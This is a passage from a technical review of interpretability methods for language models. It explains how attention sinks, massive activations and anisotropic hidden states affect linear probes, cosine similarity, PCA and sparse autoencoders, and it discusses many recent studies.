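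Massive activations often occur at attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention from many positions regardless of the token's meaning. The first token is the most common sink. Li, Tong and colleagues argue that its role as a sink originates in the untrained model, where the variance of the attention output at position *i* is 1/*i* of that at the first position, and that training builds on this imbalance.

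To test the idea, they trained small Llama-type models with a correction that equalises the variance. One version multiplied the attention output at position *i* by √*i*, and another by √(*i*/*T*), where *T* is the maximum text length of 2,048. They counted a head as a sink head if the first token received more than a quarter of its attention on average. The share of sink heads fell considerably with the first correction and to nearly zero with the second. The corrected models predicted text about as well as the uncorrected one.

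The two corrections equalise the positions in the same way, because their factors differ only by a constant, √2,048 or about 45. If only the imbalance between positions mattered, they should have worked equally well. The second also makes the attention output much smaller, especially at the first position, where only 2 per cent remains. This could prevent attention from turning the first token towards the direction that triggers massive activations. The corrections also stayed in place throughout training, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the starting point.

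Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, intervened in a trained model, Llama 2 7B. When they stopped the token at index 10 from attending to earlier tokens, it became a new sink. The token also became a sink when they moved its attention output further from the average output, but not when they only increased the output's norm. A trained model therefore responds to a token that has not mixed with others, whatever its position. These interventions do not show how the model came to respond this way.

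Other experiments from 2026 suggest that the initial imbalance is not enough to produce a sink. Sun and colleagues varied the size of the attention heads. The imbalance does not depend on head size, but sinks appeared in only 4 per cent of heads with 8 dimensions, compared with 46 per cent of heads with 128. They argue that larger heads have more room to separate the sink's key from all other keys. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports that a fixed token inserted at position 2 during training becomes the sink, although the first position still has the highest initial variance. If the fixed token is at about position 16 or later, the first token remains the sink. An early position and a constant, recognisable vector therefore both seem to help a token become the sink.

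In *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) propose that sinks cause massive activations during training. Many later positions attend to the sink, so their gradients accumulate there. Normalisation divides the gradient that reaches a hidden state by roughly that state's length, so a very long vector dampens the accumulated gradient. When Chen and colleagues reduced the gradients flowing back through the attention values, the massive activations shrank but the sinks remained.

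*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* reports that, in trained models, massive activations appear two layers before the attention sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia and in the same layer in Llama. This order differs from the one Chen and colleagues describe but does not contradict their finding, because the order across layers in a trained model need not match the order in which the features developed during training.

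Sun and colleagues also separated attention sinks from very large activations by replacing the normalisation with a function that limits each coordinate separately. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to 153, while the share of sink heads rose from 46 to 61 per cent. A model can therefore have strong attention sinks without any hidden state long enough to dominate the variance.

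## Tests of probes and similarity measures

A linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text from hidden states, can find information even when a few directions hold most of the variance. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, studied layers of Qwen3-8B in which two directions hold at least 98 per cent of the variance. A probe on the full hidden state identified which of ten languages the text was in at least 96 per cent of the time, while a probe on only those two directions did no better than chance. Methods that depend on angles, lengths or the highest-variance directions can therefore miss information that a linear probe detects easily.

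### What a linear probe computes

A probe computes *Wh* + *b* from a hidden state *h*, which gives each possible answer a score equal to a weighted sum of the entries of *h* plus a constant. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) defines probes this way and trains three on the hidden state at a sentence's full stop, to predict the sentence's subject, verb and object. The language model's weights stay fixed. High accuracy shows that a weighted sum is enough to recover the property, but not that the model uses the property.

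For a yes-or-no question, one score *w* · *h* + *b* is enough, and the logistic function turns it into a probability. Training looks for the *w* and *b* that make the correct labels most probable. Many researchers also penalise large weights. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), for example, minimises

average loss + α|*w*|²

and chooses α on held-out sentences.

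### Why rescaling does not matter without a penalty

Suppose a researcher multiplies every hidden state *x* by an invertible matrix *A*, which may stretch some directions a thousandfold and shrink others. For any probe *w* on the original data, the probe *w′* = (*A*ᵀ)⁻¹*w* on the new data gives the same score:

*w′* · *Ax* = *w*ᵀ*A*⁻¹*Ax* = *w* · *x*

Every probe on one dataset thus has an exact counterpart on the other, so the lowest possible loss and the best probe's predictions are the same for both. Adding a constant vector to all hidden states doesn't change them either, because *b* can offset it.

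This argument assumes a single best probe, but small datasets often have many. With 768 dimensions and no more than 769 examples, some probe will usually fit any labels perfectly. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* that gradient descent then tends towards the perfect probe with the smallest weights relative to its margin. The size of the weights depends on the scale of the data, so the invariance fails even without an explicit penalty on the weights.

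Most other methods depend on dot products between hidden states. After the transformation, the dot product of *x* and *y* is *x*ᵀ*A*ᵀ*Ay*, which equals the original for all vectors only if *A* is a rotation or reflection. Cosine similarities and nearest neighbours therefore change, as do scores from a difference-of-means direction, which is the average hidden state of one class minus that of another.

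In a simple example, three hidden states have two entries each. The first entry is large and irrelevant, and the second is 1 for past tense and −1 for present tense.

| | Original | First entry divided by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A (past) | (10, 1) | (0.1, 1) |
| B (present) | (10, −1) | (0.1, −1) |
| C (past) | (−10, 1) | (−0.1, 1) |
| Cosine of A and B | 0.98 | −0.98 |
| Cosine of A and C | −0.98 | 0.98 |
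| Nearest neighbour of A | B | C |
| Probe weights | (0.02, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Probe scores for A, B, C | 1.2, −0.8, 0.8 | 1.2, −0.8, 0.8 |
| Sum of squared weights | 1.0004 | 5 |

The similarities reverse, but the probe gives identical scores. However, its squared weights go from 1 to 5, so a penalty on them would differ between the two versions.

The difference of means works poorly on the original version. If the first entry has a standard deviation of 10 and there are 50 examples of each tense, chance typically separates the two averages by about 2 along that entry. The real difference along the second entry is also 2, so the resulting direction gives the two entries about equal weight and gets the tense right on only about 54 per cent of new examples.

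Holstege and colleagues show exactly how a penalty favours strong directions. Let λᵢ be the variance along axis *i* of the cloud, and let *v*ᵢ be the probe's weight on that axis after rescaling the axis to variance 1. The penalty is then

α Σ *v*ᵢ²/λᵢ

In the earlier example with 768 dimensions and 60 per cent of the variance in one direction, each of the other directions has about 1/1,150 of the dominant one's variance. Using a weak direction to the same extent incurs a penalty about 1,150 times as large. A constant offset has no such effect if the penalty excludes *b*, so the effect depends on the centred spectrum rather than the mean share.

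Whitening the data first removes this preference. *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks* (2016) proves that if a method is unaffected by rotations, whitening the data before applying it keeps its predictions on that data the same under every invertible transformation. Principal component analysis (PCA) ranks directions by variance and lacks this invariance, as *Discriminative Features via Generalized Eigenvectors* (2013) notes.

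### Probes on randomised models

Hidden states can be useful to a probe even when the model's weights are random. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis without correction for multiple comparisons found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The paper compares probes on a trained language model with probes on 100 randomised copies to check for similar false findings.

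| Property | Hidden states | Weights randomised | Trained model against guessing | Trained model against randomised copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT, averaged over the text | all | better in every layer | no significant difference in any layer |
| Part of speech | BERT, one per token | all | better | better only in the middle layers |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160M, averaged over the name | attention and MLPs, not embeddings | Z ≈ 100 at the embedding layer | Z ≈ 25 in the final layers |

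Z is the difference from the baseline, measured in standard deviations. The paper reports the BERT results as plots, so it gives numerical effect sizes only for the place experiment.

A probe can predict a review's sentiment from random embeddings because the embeddings of different tokens are nearly at right angles, so their average over the review roughly records which words occur in it. The probe can then learn that "awful" predicts a negative review. A probe can also often predict a word's part of speech from its random embedding, because many words nearly always have the same one.

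The sentiment test used only 1,000 texts, so an accuracy of 75 per cent has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, and the test could have missed a small gain from training. The effect size relative to the randomised models also rose in the later layers. The result is good evidence that above-chance accuracy means little on this task, but weaker evidence that BERT's layers add nothing.

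In the place experiment, a probe on Pythia's trained embeddings explained about 45 per cent of the variation in the coordinates (an R² of 0.45). Random attention and MLP layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did better, but the paper describes the improvement as slight. A slight improvement can still produce a Z of 25, because Z also depends on how much the baselines vary. If their R² had a standard deviation of 0.004, a gain of 0.1 would give a Z of 25.

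### Why the gain over the baseline matters

Suppose a probe on a trained model is right 80 per cent of the time on a question where guessing gets 50, and a probe on an untrained copy gets 74. Then 24 of the 30 points above chance require no training, and only the other 6 are evidence that the model has learned something. Comparing the trained model only with guessing would attribute all 30 points to training. Comparing it with the untrained copy also accounts for the architecture's effects on the hidden states, including the common direction that untrained layers can create.

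A layer can have the property even if the probe scores only slightly higher on the trained model than on the untrained copy. If the tokens almost determine the answer, the probe's score on the untrained copy is already close to the maximum. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore suggests adding a task whose answer a linear probe cannot read from the tokens.

The choice of baseline determines what the gain measures. The BERT experiments randomise the whole model, so their gain includes what the trained embeddings contribute. The Pythia experiment keeps the trained embeddings, so its gain measures only what the trained layers contribute. The paper also proposes a random rotation of the hidden states as a baseline, but this would only test claims about individual coordinates. Most probes should score exactly the same after a rotation, because it changes neither the fit nor the sum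 of squared weights.

Anisotropy can distort a comparison of probe scores between trained and untrained models if the probe has a penalty. The two models spread their variance differently, so the same penalty strength α may penalise use of the relevant direction more heavily in one than in the other. A lower score for the untrained model could then reflect the penalty rather than missing information. Choosing α separately for each model reduces this problem.

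### Cosine similarity in trained models

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the cosine similarity of two hidden states into the contributions of individual coordinates. In two late layers of XLNet, one of the 768 coordinates accounted for more than 99 per cent of the average cosine similarity between random tokens.

A coordinate with a large constant value would raise all cosines without necessarily changing which pairs are most similar. To test whether the top coordinates also affect the relative similarity of pairs, Timkey and van Schijndel removed those coordinates and correlated the new cosines with the old ones. The table gives the squared correlation.

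| Model and layer | Top coordinate removed | Top three removed |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.028 | 0.024 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.819 | 0.232 |

In BERT and XLNet, one coordinate was enough to change almost completely which pairs looked similar. Timkey and van Schijndel conclude that the variation in cosine similarity comes from these few coordinates. That does not quite follow. If one coordinate has a large constant value *c* and *u* and *v* are the remaining parts of the two vectors, their cosine is approximately

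1 − |*u* − *v*|²/(2*c*²)

The cosine then depends on the distance between *u* and *v*, and therefore on their lengths as well as their angle. Removing the constant makes it depend only on the angle, which can change the ranking even if the removed coordinate never varied. In either case, the cosine of the raw hidden states is a poor measure of the angle between the vectors formed by the other 767 coordinates.

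Timkey and van Schijndel set single coordinates to zero in the last four layers and measured how much the models' predicted probabilities changed. The coordinates that dominated cosine similarity were not the ones whose zeroing changed the predictions most. This mismatch was smallest in BERT's final layer.

Such problems can affect a study's conclusions. Earlier studies of code models placed C-like languages or Go at the centre of the programming languages. Diera and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state, compared programs of similar length, and found groups of related languages but no single centre. Descriptions in English were closest to scripting languages such as Python and Ruby. Diera and colleagues also used different models and data, so the corrections may not explain the whole disagreement.

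Cosine similarity also fails for reasons other than anisotropy. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) compared sentences with a paraphrase and with a distractor that shares most of the words but has a different meaning. In many layers, the distractor was often closer to the original sentence than the paraphrase was. Models trained to measure similarity handled distractors with changed names almost perfectly, but still struggled when only a colour or the relation between two objects changed. Removing a dominant direction would not necessarily fix this, because the remaining directions may also reflect wording more than meaning.

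### A sharing score that uses two directions

Holmström and colleagues compared four measures of how similarly multilingual models represent different languages. They ran 1,012 sentences, each in ten languages, through 21 models with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. In the layers where sharing across languages peaked, the average cosine between randomly chosen hidden states was between 0.86 and 0.99.

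One of the measures, the dominance score, uses PCA to keep the directions that account for 98 per cent of the variance. It then fits a normal distribution to each language's tokens and counts how many tokens fit another language's distribution better than their own. A high score is meant to indicate that the languages share a representation. The neighbour score uses the full hidden state and checks whether a token's five nearest neighbours come from other languages.

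| Model | Average cosine | Directions kept | Dominance score | Neighbour score | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 0.86 | 20 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 2 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

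"Transfer" is the average score on five tasks in other languages after fine-tuning on English. XGLM-4.5B transfers nearly as well as BLOOM-7.1B, but its dominance score is as low as that of OPT-6.7B, which was trained mostly on English.

PCA kept two directions for every model with a high dominance score. Two is the minimum the procedure allows, so a single direction may hold 98 per cent of the variance in some of these models. In the middle layers, language probes on the two directions fell to chance, while probes on the directions PCA discarded reached 96 to 99 per cent accuracy. The score therefore measured overlap in a plane that contained almost no information about language. If ten languages are indistinguishable in that plane, a token's own language fits best one time in ten, which gives a score of 0.9. This is close to the scores of Qwen3-8B (0.90) and SmolLM3-3B (0.89).

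The comparison between the probes is somewhat uneven, because one uses two directions and the other uses thousands. Probes on two randomly chosen directions would show how much of the gap this difference explains. The difference cannot explain why the dominance score is misleading, since the score uses the same two directions as the first probe.

The plane may mostly reflect massive activations. In Qwen3-8B, these last from layer 7 to near the end, and the dominance score peaks at layer 14. If so, the top direction would mainly separate the first token of each sentence from the rest, which has little to do with language. Holmström and colleagues do not test this, but leaving out the first position would be a simple check.

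The average cosine cannot predict this failure. OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B both have an average cosine of 0.99, but the variance in OPT-6.7B is spread over thousands of directions. Its cosine is high because its hidden states share a large offset, which PCA subtracts. In the OPT and XGLM models, probes on the retained directions were about as accurate as probes on the full hidden state.

Across the 21 models, the rank correlation with transfer was 0.90 for the neighbour score and 0.52 for the dominance score. It was 0.84 for a measure that correlates each coordinate separately across translations, and 0.14 for centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the distances between sentences in two languages. Holmström and colleagues suggest that the shared direction inflates CKA, but they centre the data before computing it, which removes any constant offset. A more likely reason is that CKA gives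 much more weight to high-variance directions.

The neighbour score also depends on cosines, but subtracting the average changed its peak value by at most 0.010 for comparisons of individual tokens and by up to 0.127 for comparisons of sentence averages. The larger change would be expected if averaging raises the mean share.

### Do concepts avoid high-variance directions?

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, argue that concept directions tend to lie away from the directions of high variance. They studied 27 contrasts between words, such as male and female or present and past tense, in 17 models. For each contrast, they averaged the differences between the final-layer hidden states of paired words.

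Their ranking puts a direction high if the unembedding matrix's token vectors have large components along it, regardless of the variance of the hidden states. The result therefore bears only indirectly on anisotropy in hidden states, where other directions may dominate.

Each concept's score is based on two running totals taken down the ranking, the share of the unembedding variance and the share of the concept direction's squared length. The score is 0 if both grow at the same rate and negative if the concept's share lags behind. The average over all 17 models was −0.282.

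Zero is a misleading baseline, because random directions also score below it. The top tenth of the ranking holds 26 to 52 per cent of the variance in the models where Acharya and colleagues report it, but it holds on average only 10 per cent of a random direction's squared length. In nine Qwen models, random directions scored between −0.16 and −0.21, and concepts scored between −0.22 and −0.40. The concepts lay further down the ranking than random directions, but by much less than their raw scores suggest.

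Some models do not show this tendency. In Llama-3.2-3B, concepts and random directions both reach half of their squared length after 77.1 per cent of the variance. In OLMoE, concepts reach half after 62 per cent and random directions after 74 per cent.

Subtracting paired words cancels whatever the two have in common, which could remove strong directions automatically. Acharya and colleagues checked for this with two other methods:

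- **Linear probes** scored −0.185 in Qwen2.5-3B, where random directions scored −0.175 and the differences between words −0.272. The probe result is thus hardly different from chance.
- **Sparse autoencoder directions** scored between −0.19 and −0.28 in three models. Acharya and colleagues do not report matching scores for random directions in these models, so the size of the effect is unclear.

They regard the probes as a conservative test because the penalty favours strong directions. However, the penalty favours the directions in which the hidden states vary most, and these need not rank high in the unembedding matrix. In Gemma-2-9B, the probes failed on 25 of the 27 concepts, with an accuracy of 50 per cent. Acharya and colleagues suspect that the uncentred inputs caused the failures. In theory the constant *b* compensates for an offset, but in practice a large offset can make a probe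 difficult to train.

Acharya and colleagues also compared the effects of the strong and weak directions. Adding only the part of a concept that lies in the top tenth of the ranking raised Gemma-2-2B's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 4.8 per cent, while adding only the part in the bottom tenth raised it by 1.8 per cent. Two Llama models showed the same asymmetry, but Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B did not. They chose which strengths to highlight after seeing the results.

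In six of eight models, part-of-speech probes did better on the top tenth of directions than on the bottom tenth, by 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points. In the other two, both Qwen2.5 models, they did better on the bottom tenth. Probes scored 78 to 86 per cent on the full hidden state, far more than on either tenth. In Llama-3.1-8B, they scored 64.1 per cent on the top tenth, 62.5 on the bottom tenth and 60.2 on random sets of directions of the same size. Grammatical information is therefore spread over the whole ranking, and is at most slightly concentrated at the top.

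### What this means for keeping only the top components

Researchers often reduce hidden states to their top principal components before plotting, clustering or comparing them. A threshold such as 98 per cent of the variance limits only the squared reconstruction error. If one direction holds 98 per cent of the variance, the procedure can discard every other direction and still meet the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 90 per cent did not change the collapse that Holmström and colleagues found.

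Their language probes are the strongest evidence of the danger because they use the hidden states' own principal components. The results of Acharya and colleagues are weaker evidence that the same holds for other concepts. Neither study justifies the opposite rule of discarding the top components and relying on the rest, because the retained directions in OPT and XGLM contained nearly all the information about language.

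A researcher can check whether the discarded components hold a property in a particular case by training one probe on them and another on the retained components, choosing the penalty separately for each. Probes on the same number of random directions would show what to expect from the number of directions alone. If the discarded components predict the property well and the retained ones do not, a plot or cluster analysis of the retained components will not show the property.

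### A check outside transformers

Mamba is a language model without attention that processes text from left to right, updating a fixed-size state after each token. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) found an average cosine similarity of 0.9999 between the final states of different sentences in a 130-million-parameter Mamba model. They then froze the model and trained small classifiers on several kinds of vectors from it, using RoBERTa, a transformer of similar size, for comparison.

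| Vector | Average cosine | Sentiment, accuracy (%) | Acceptability, correlation | Paraphrase, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, final state | 0.9992 | 79.0 | 0.000 | 69.9 |
| Mamba, output every 32 tokens | 0.9999 | 80.5 | 0.246 | 73.0 |
| Mamba, average output | 0.9966 | 84.4 | 0.253 | 71.4 |
| RoBERTa, average | 0.9839 | 87.7 | 0.475 | 76.6 |

The cosines in the table come from a separate set of sentences, so the first is slightly below 0.9999. The sentiment results are from a single run, and the others are averages over three runs.

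On the acceptability task, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, the classifier on the final state gave the same answer for all 1,043 test sentences. Wagh and Singh attribute this to the classifier's nearly constant input. But sentiment could be classified from the same model's final states with 79 per cent accuracy, so those states must have varied enough for a classifier to use. The outputs taken every 32 tokens had an even higher average cosine and still gave a correlation of 0.246 on acceptability.

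An average cosine of 0.9999 means that the typical deviation from the shared direction is about 1 per cent of a vector's length, which is far above the rounding error of a 32-bit number. An ideal linear probe would ignore the shared part and amplify the rest. Wagh and Singh's classifiers were small neural networks, trained for ten passes through the data, and they began with LayerNorm, which leaves most of a shared direction in place. They could have failed on acceptability because of how they were trained or because the information was missing. Repeating the test after subtracting the average state and rescaling what remains would help to show which.

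## Tests of sparse autoencoders on anisotropic and untrained activations

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct 99.6 per cent of the variance in GPT-2's middle-layer hidden states and still miss 14 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found such a gap in every language model they measured, and the gap was widest where one direction held the most variance. A large average hidden state can also prevent many of the autoencoder's features from ever firing.

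### Training a sparse autoencoder

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find directions that each stand for one recognisable thing, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied the method to the 512 numbers inside the MLP of a one-layer transformer. Later studies mostly apply it to hidden states. An encoder turns a vector *x* into a list of feature activations *f*, and a decoder turns the list back into a vector:

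*f* = ReLU(*W*(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

*x̂* = *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

The matrix *W*, the vectors *b* and *c* and the feature directions *d*ᵢ are all learned. There are many more features than dimensions, 4,096 for 512 in the main run of Bricken and colleagues. Training minimises

|*x* − *x̂*|² + βΣ*f*ᵢ

The second term penalises feature activations, so most features are zero for any given token. A TopK autoencoder keeps the *k* largest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero, instead of using this penalty.

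The squared error is a sum over the axes of the hidden states. If one axis holds 60 per cent of the variance and 767 others share the rest equally, an autoencoder that reconstructs only the dominant axis has 60 per cent less error than one that always returns the average. Reconstructing all the other axes perfectly, but not the dominant one, reduces the error by only 40 per cent. Training can therefore reduce the error most by reconstructing the dominant direction, whether or not that direction interests the researcher.

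### What the reconstruction score leaves out

The usual score is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the average squared error divided by the total variance. Let *w* be the top direction's share of the variance, or the centred ratio. The score then splits into two parts:

total unexplained = *w* × (unexplained along the top direction) + (1 − *w*) × (unexplained elsewhere)

Delisle and Tan trained TopK autoencoders with *k* = 64 on the middle layers of ten models, using Wikipedia passages of at most 128 tokens. The autoencoders reconstructed the top direction almost perfectly, so the first part of the score was close to zero. In GPT-2, *w* is 0.9685, which makes the total score about 1/32 of the score for the other directions.

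| Model | Top direction's share of variance (%) | Unexplained, total (%) | Unexplained outside the top direction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9 | 0.44 | 14.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2 | 0.86 | 22.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7 | 0.83 | 25.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9 | 0.04 | 33.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3 | 6.7 | 21.7 |

The autoencoder for Qwen has the best total score of these and the one for Gemma has the worst, but Qwen's is the worst outside the top direction.

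Delisle and Tan call the variance outside the top direction "content variance". The term can mislead, because both scores cover the same tokens, including the first position and function words such as "the". However, the top direction does carry little information about a text's content. On four text-classification tasks, probes on GPT-2's full hidden states averaged 80.0 per cent accuracy, and removing the top direction made no difference. Probes on the top direction alone averaged 38 per cent, compared with roughly 35 per cent for guessing.

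The gap shrinks as texts get longer, because first positions make up a smaller share of the tokens. For one published Pythia-160M autoencoder, the error outside the top direction was 8.1 times the total with texts of 128 tokens, 3.0 times with 512 and 1.5 times with 2,049. The results in the table come from short passages, so the gap there is close to its largest.

Leaving out the first position reduces the top direction's share from 97 to 4 per cent in GPT-2 and from 97 to 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. The share stays above 99 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B and only falls from 96 to 92 per cent in Pythia-1.4B, so other positions in these two models must also have extreme values.

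### Important features that change with the random seed

Researchers often rank features by importance, measured by how much the language model's predictions worsen when they set a feature to zero. Delisle and Tan trained the same GPT-2 autoencoder from several random starting points and counted features from different runs as matching if the cosine between their directions was at least 0.7. About 47 per cent of all features had a match in another run, but only 5.5 per cent of the 50 most important ones did.

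The cause is that a TopK autoencoder can build the top direction in many equally good ways. Let *v* be that direction and *u* any direction at right angles to it. Two features could point along

cos θ *v* + sin θ *u* and cos θ *v* − sin θ *u*

When both features in a pair are equally active, their parts along *u* cancel and only a multiple of *v* remains. This holds for any *u*, so each run settles on different features. If a researcher sets one of the pair to zero, nothing cancels the other's *u* part, and it distorts the hidden state. In GPT-2, removing only the parts of the top 50 features outside *v* did 97.5 per cent as much damage as removing the whole features. Many of these features therefore look important because they have to cancel one another in the autoencoder, so their apparent importance is weak evidence about the language model.

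A penalty on activity discourages such pairs, because they need 1/cos θ times as much total activation as a single feature along *v*. Adding a small penalty to the TopK autoencoder raised the matching rate of the top 50 features from 6 to 95 per cent and left the reconstruction error almost unchanged. In another experiment, ignoring the first position when ranking the features raised the rate from 5.5 to 70 per cent without retraining.

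### Which preprocessing helped

All these autoencoders received centred hidden states, so subtracting the average does not solve the problem. Delisle and Tan propose a bypass. They remove the component along the top direction, train the autoencoder on what is left, and add the component back to its output. They compared this with other methods on a smaller set of texts. On those texts, the standard GPT-2 autoencoder failed to explain 0.43% of the total variance and 13.7% of the variance outside the top direction.

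| Method | GPT-2, total | GPT-2, outside top direction | Qwen-2.5-7B, total | Qwen-2.5-7B, outside top direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centring only | 0.43 | 13.7 | 0.040 | 32.3 |
| Bypass | 0.43 | 13.4 | 0.025 | 20.2 |
| Whitening | 0.49 | 13.4 | 0.096 | 19.6 |
| Rescaling to equal length | 0.44 | 13.8 | 0.059 | 47.4 |
| Training without very long vectors | 353 | 7,687 | 31.5 | 25,329 |

Bypass and whitening helped a great deal in Qwen but hardly at all in GPT-2. Whitening more than doubled Qwen's total error even though it improved everything outside the top direction, so a researcher who looked only at the total would have rejected it.

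In a larger test on Qwen, two-thirds of the bypass's gain came from the 1.9 per cent of tokens that had very long vectors. For such a token, about 63 of the standard autoencoder's 64 active features were partly aligned with the top direction. On the remaining tokens, the bypass reduced the error outside the top direction by about 15 per cent.

The errors in the last row are huge because those autoencoders' training data contained no very long vectors. On ordinary tokens, the filtered GPT-2 autoencoder was about as good as the others, but the filtered Qwen autoencoder was worse than the standard one. Qwen Scope, a published set of autoencoders for Qwen3-8B, was also trained without extreme vectors. At the early and middle layers that Delisle and Tan tested, its error outside the top direction was 92 to 220 times the total on all tokens, but only 1.03 times once they excluded the 0.8 per cent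 of tokens with the longest vectors. Such an autoencoder can be sound for ordinary tokens but is not suitable for the first position.

Replacing a model's hidden states with reconstructions increases its prediction error. Delisle and Tan found that the bypass also reduced this increase, by 44 per cent in Qwen, 8 per cent in GPT-2 and 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B.

### Features that never fire

Without centring, a large average hidden state can leave most of an autoencoder's features permanently inactive. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, show that this happens before training starts. With the biases at zero, the number that enters feature *i*'s ReLU is

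*w*ᵢ · *x* = *w*ᵢ · *μ* + *w*ᵢ · (*x* − *μ*)

where *w*ᵢ is the feature's row of encoder weights and *μ* the average hidden state. The term *w*ᵢ · *μ* is the same for every token. If it is strongly negative, no token can bring the sum above zero. The feature then receives no gradient and is dead. If it is strongly positive, the feature fires on everything, and in a TopK autoencoder it keeps other features out of the top *k*.

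Their predictor of dead features is

γ = |*μ*| / |*σ*|

where *σ* lists the standard deviation of each coordinate. Since |*σ*|² is the total variance, γ is another way to express the mean share, which equals γ²/(1 + γ²). For random encoder weights and 100,000 tokens, the expected fraction of features that never rise above zero is

Φ(−4.26/γ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The constant 4.26 is roughly how many standard deviations the largest of 100,000 normal draws lies above the average. A similar formula, accurate when γ is above about 3, gives the fraction that never reaches the top *k*. The table shows the results for an autoencoder that keeps 64 of 8,192 features.

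| γ | Mean share | Never above zero (%) | Never in the top 64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.001 | formula inaccurate |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.7 | formula inaccurate |
| 4 | 0.94 | 14 | 91 |
| 8 | 0.985 | 30 | 97 |
| 15 | 0.996 | 39 | 98 |

Simon and colleagues tested the prediction on 454 combinations of model and layer, including models of images, proteins and DNA. The rank correlation between γ and the initial share of dead features was 0.82 for features that never rise above zero and 0.89 for features that never reach the top *k*. At the start, 98 per cent of features were dead in AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures and has a γ of about 15.

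GPT-2 has a γ below 1 and almost no dead features, even though one direction holds 97 per cent of its centred variance. Its massive activations barely change the mean. Dead features come mainly from coordinates that are large for every token, so the mean share, rather than the centred ratio, predicts them.

Training can revive dead features if the bias *b* converges to the average, but this is slow. On artificial data with γ up to 5, *b* came within about 1 per cent of the average in 200,000 steps. With γ at 30 or more, 75 to 90 per cent of features were still dead after two million steps. Setting *b* to the average before training avoids this delay. In one layer of the protein model ESM3, with a γ of about 8, this cut the share of dead features at the end of training from about 75 per cent to almost none. A centred autoencoder with 2,048 features captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts,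 while an uncentred one with 8,192 features captured 73.

Centring is therefore essential when γ is high. It made little difference to dead features in language models, because Simon and colleagues could train autoencoders with no dead features on every model they tried.

In Evo1, a model of DNA, four of the 4,096 axes hold 99 per cent of the variance, so only features aligned with those axes can enter the top *k*. Even after centring, 73 per cent of features were dead at the start of training and about 58 per cent at the end. Whitening reduced the initial share to zero. Simon and colleagues recommend whitening when the effective rank of the normalised hidden states is below about 2 per cent of the number of dimensions, or about 15 in a 768-dimensional model.

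### Does whitening make features more useful?

Few autoencoder features die in language models, but whitening might still improve the features. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2026) trained autoencoders on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B with and without whitening, and evaluated them with SAEBench, a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders. The table shows the average scores for TopK autoencoders.

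| Measure | Without whitening | With whitening |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of probes on a single feature | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Explained variance | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Preserved prediction quality | 0.990 | 0.968 |

Whitening made individual features better predictors of properties such as a text's topic, but slightly worsened reconstruction. On two tests of whether removing features affects only the intended concept, whitening did not significantly change the scores of TopK autoencoders. It raised the scores of autoencoders with an activity penalty from 0.176 to 0.271 on one test and from 0.021 to 0.098 on the other.

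Sarawatula and Klindt convert each reconstruction back to the original scale before they compute the error, so whitening does not reduce the weight of dominant directions in the training error. Whitening must help in some other way, perhaps by changing the scale on which features compete or by making the training problem easier to solve. They argue that it makes training easier, but their evidence for this is a simulation in two dimensions.

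The gain probably does not come from the dominant direction alone either. Delisle and Tan also trained probes on single features from nearby layers of the same two models. With the bypass, average accuracy went from 55.6 to 55.5 per cent in Pythia-160M and from 59.2 to 58.5 per cent in Gemma-2-2B. They used different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests whitening helps by changing the balance among the many weaker directions.

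### Autoencoders on randomised transformers

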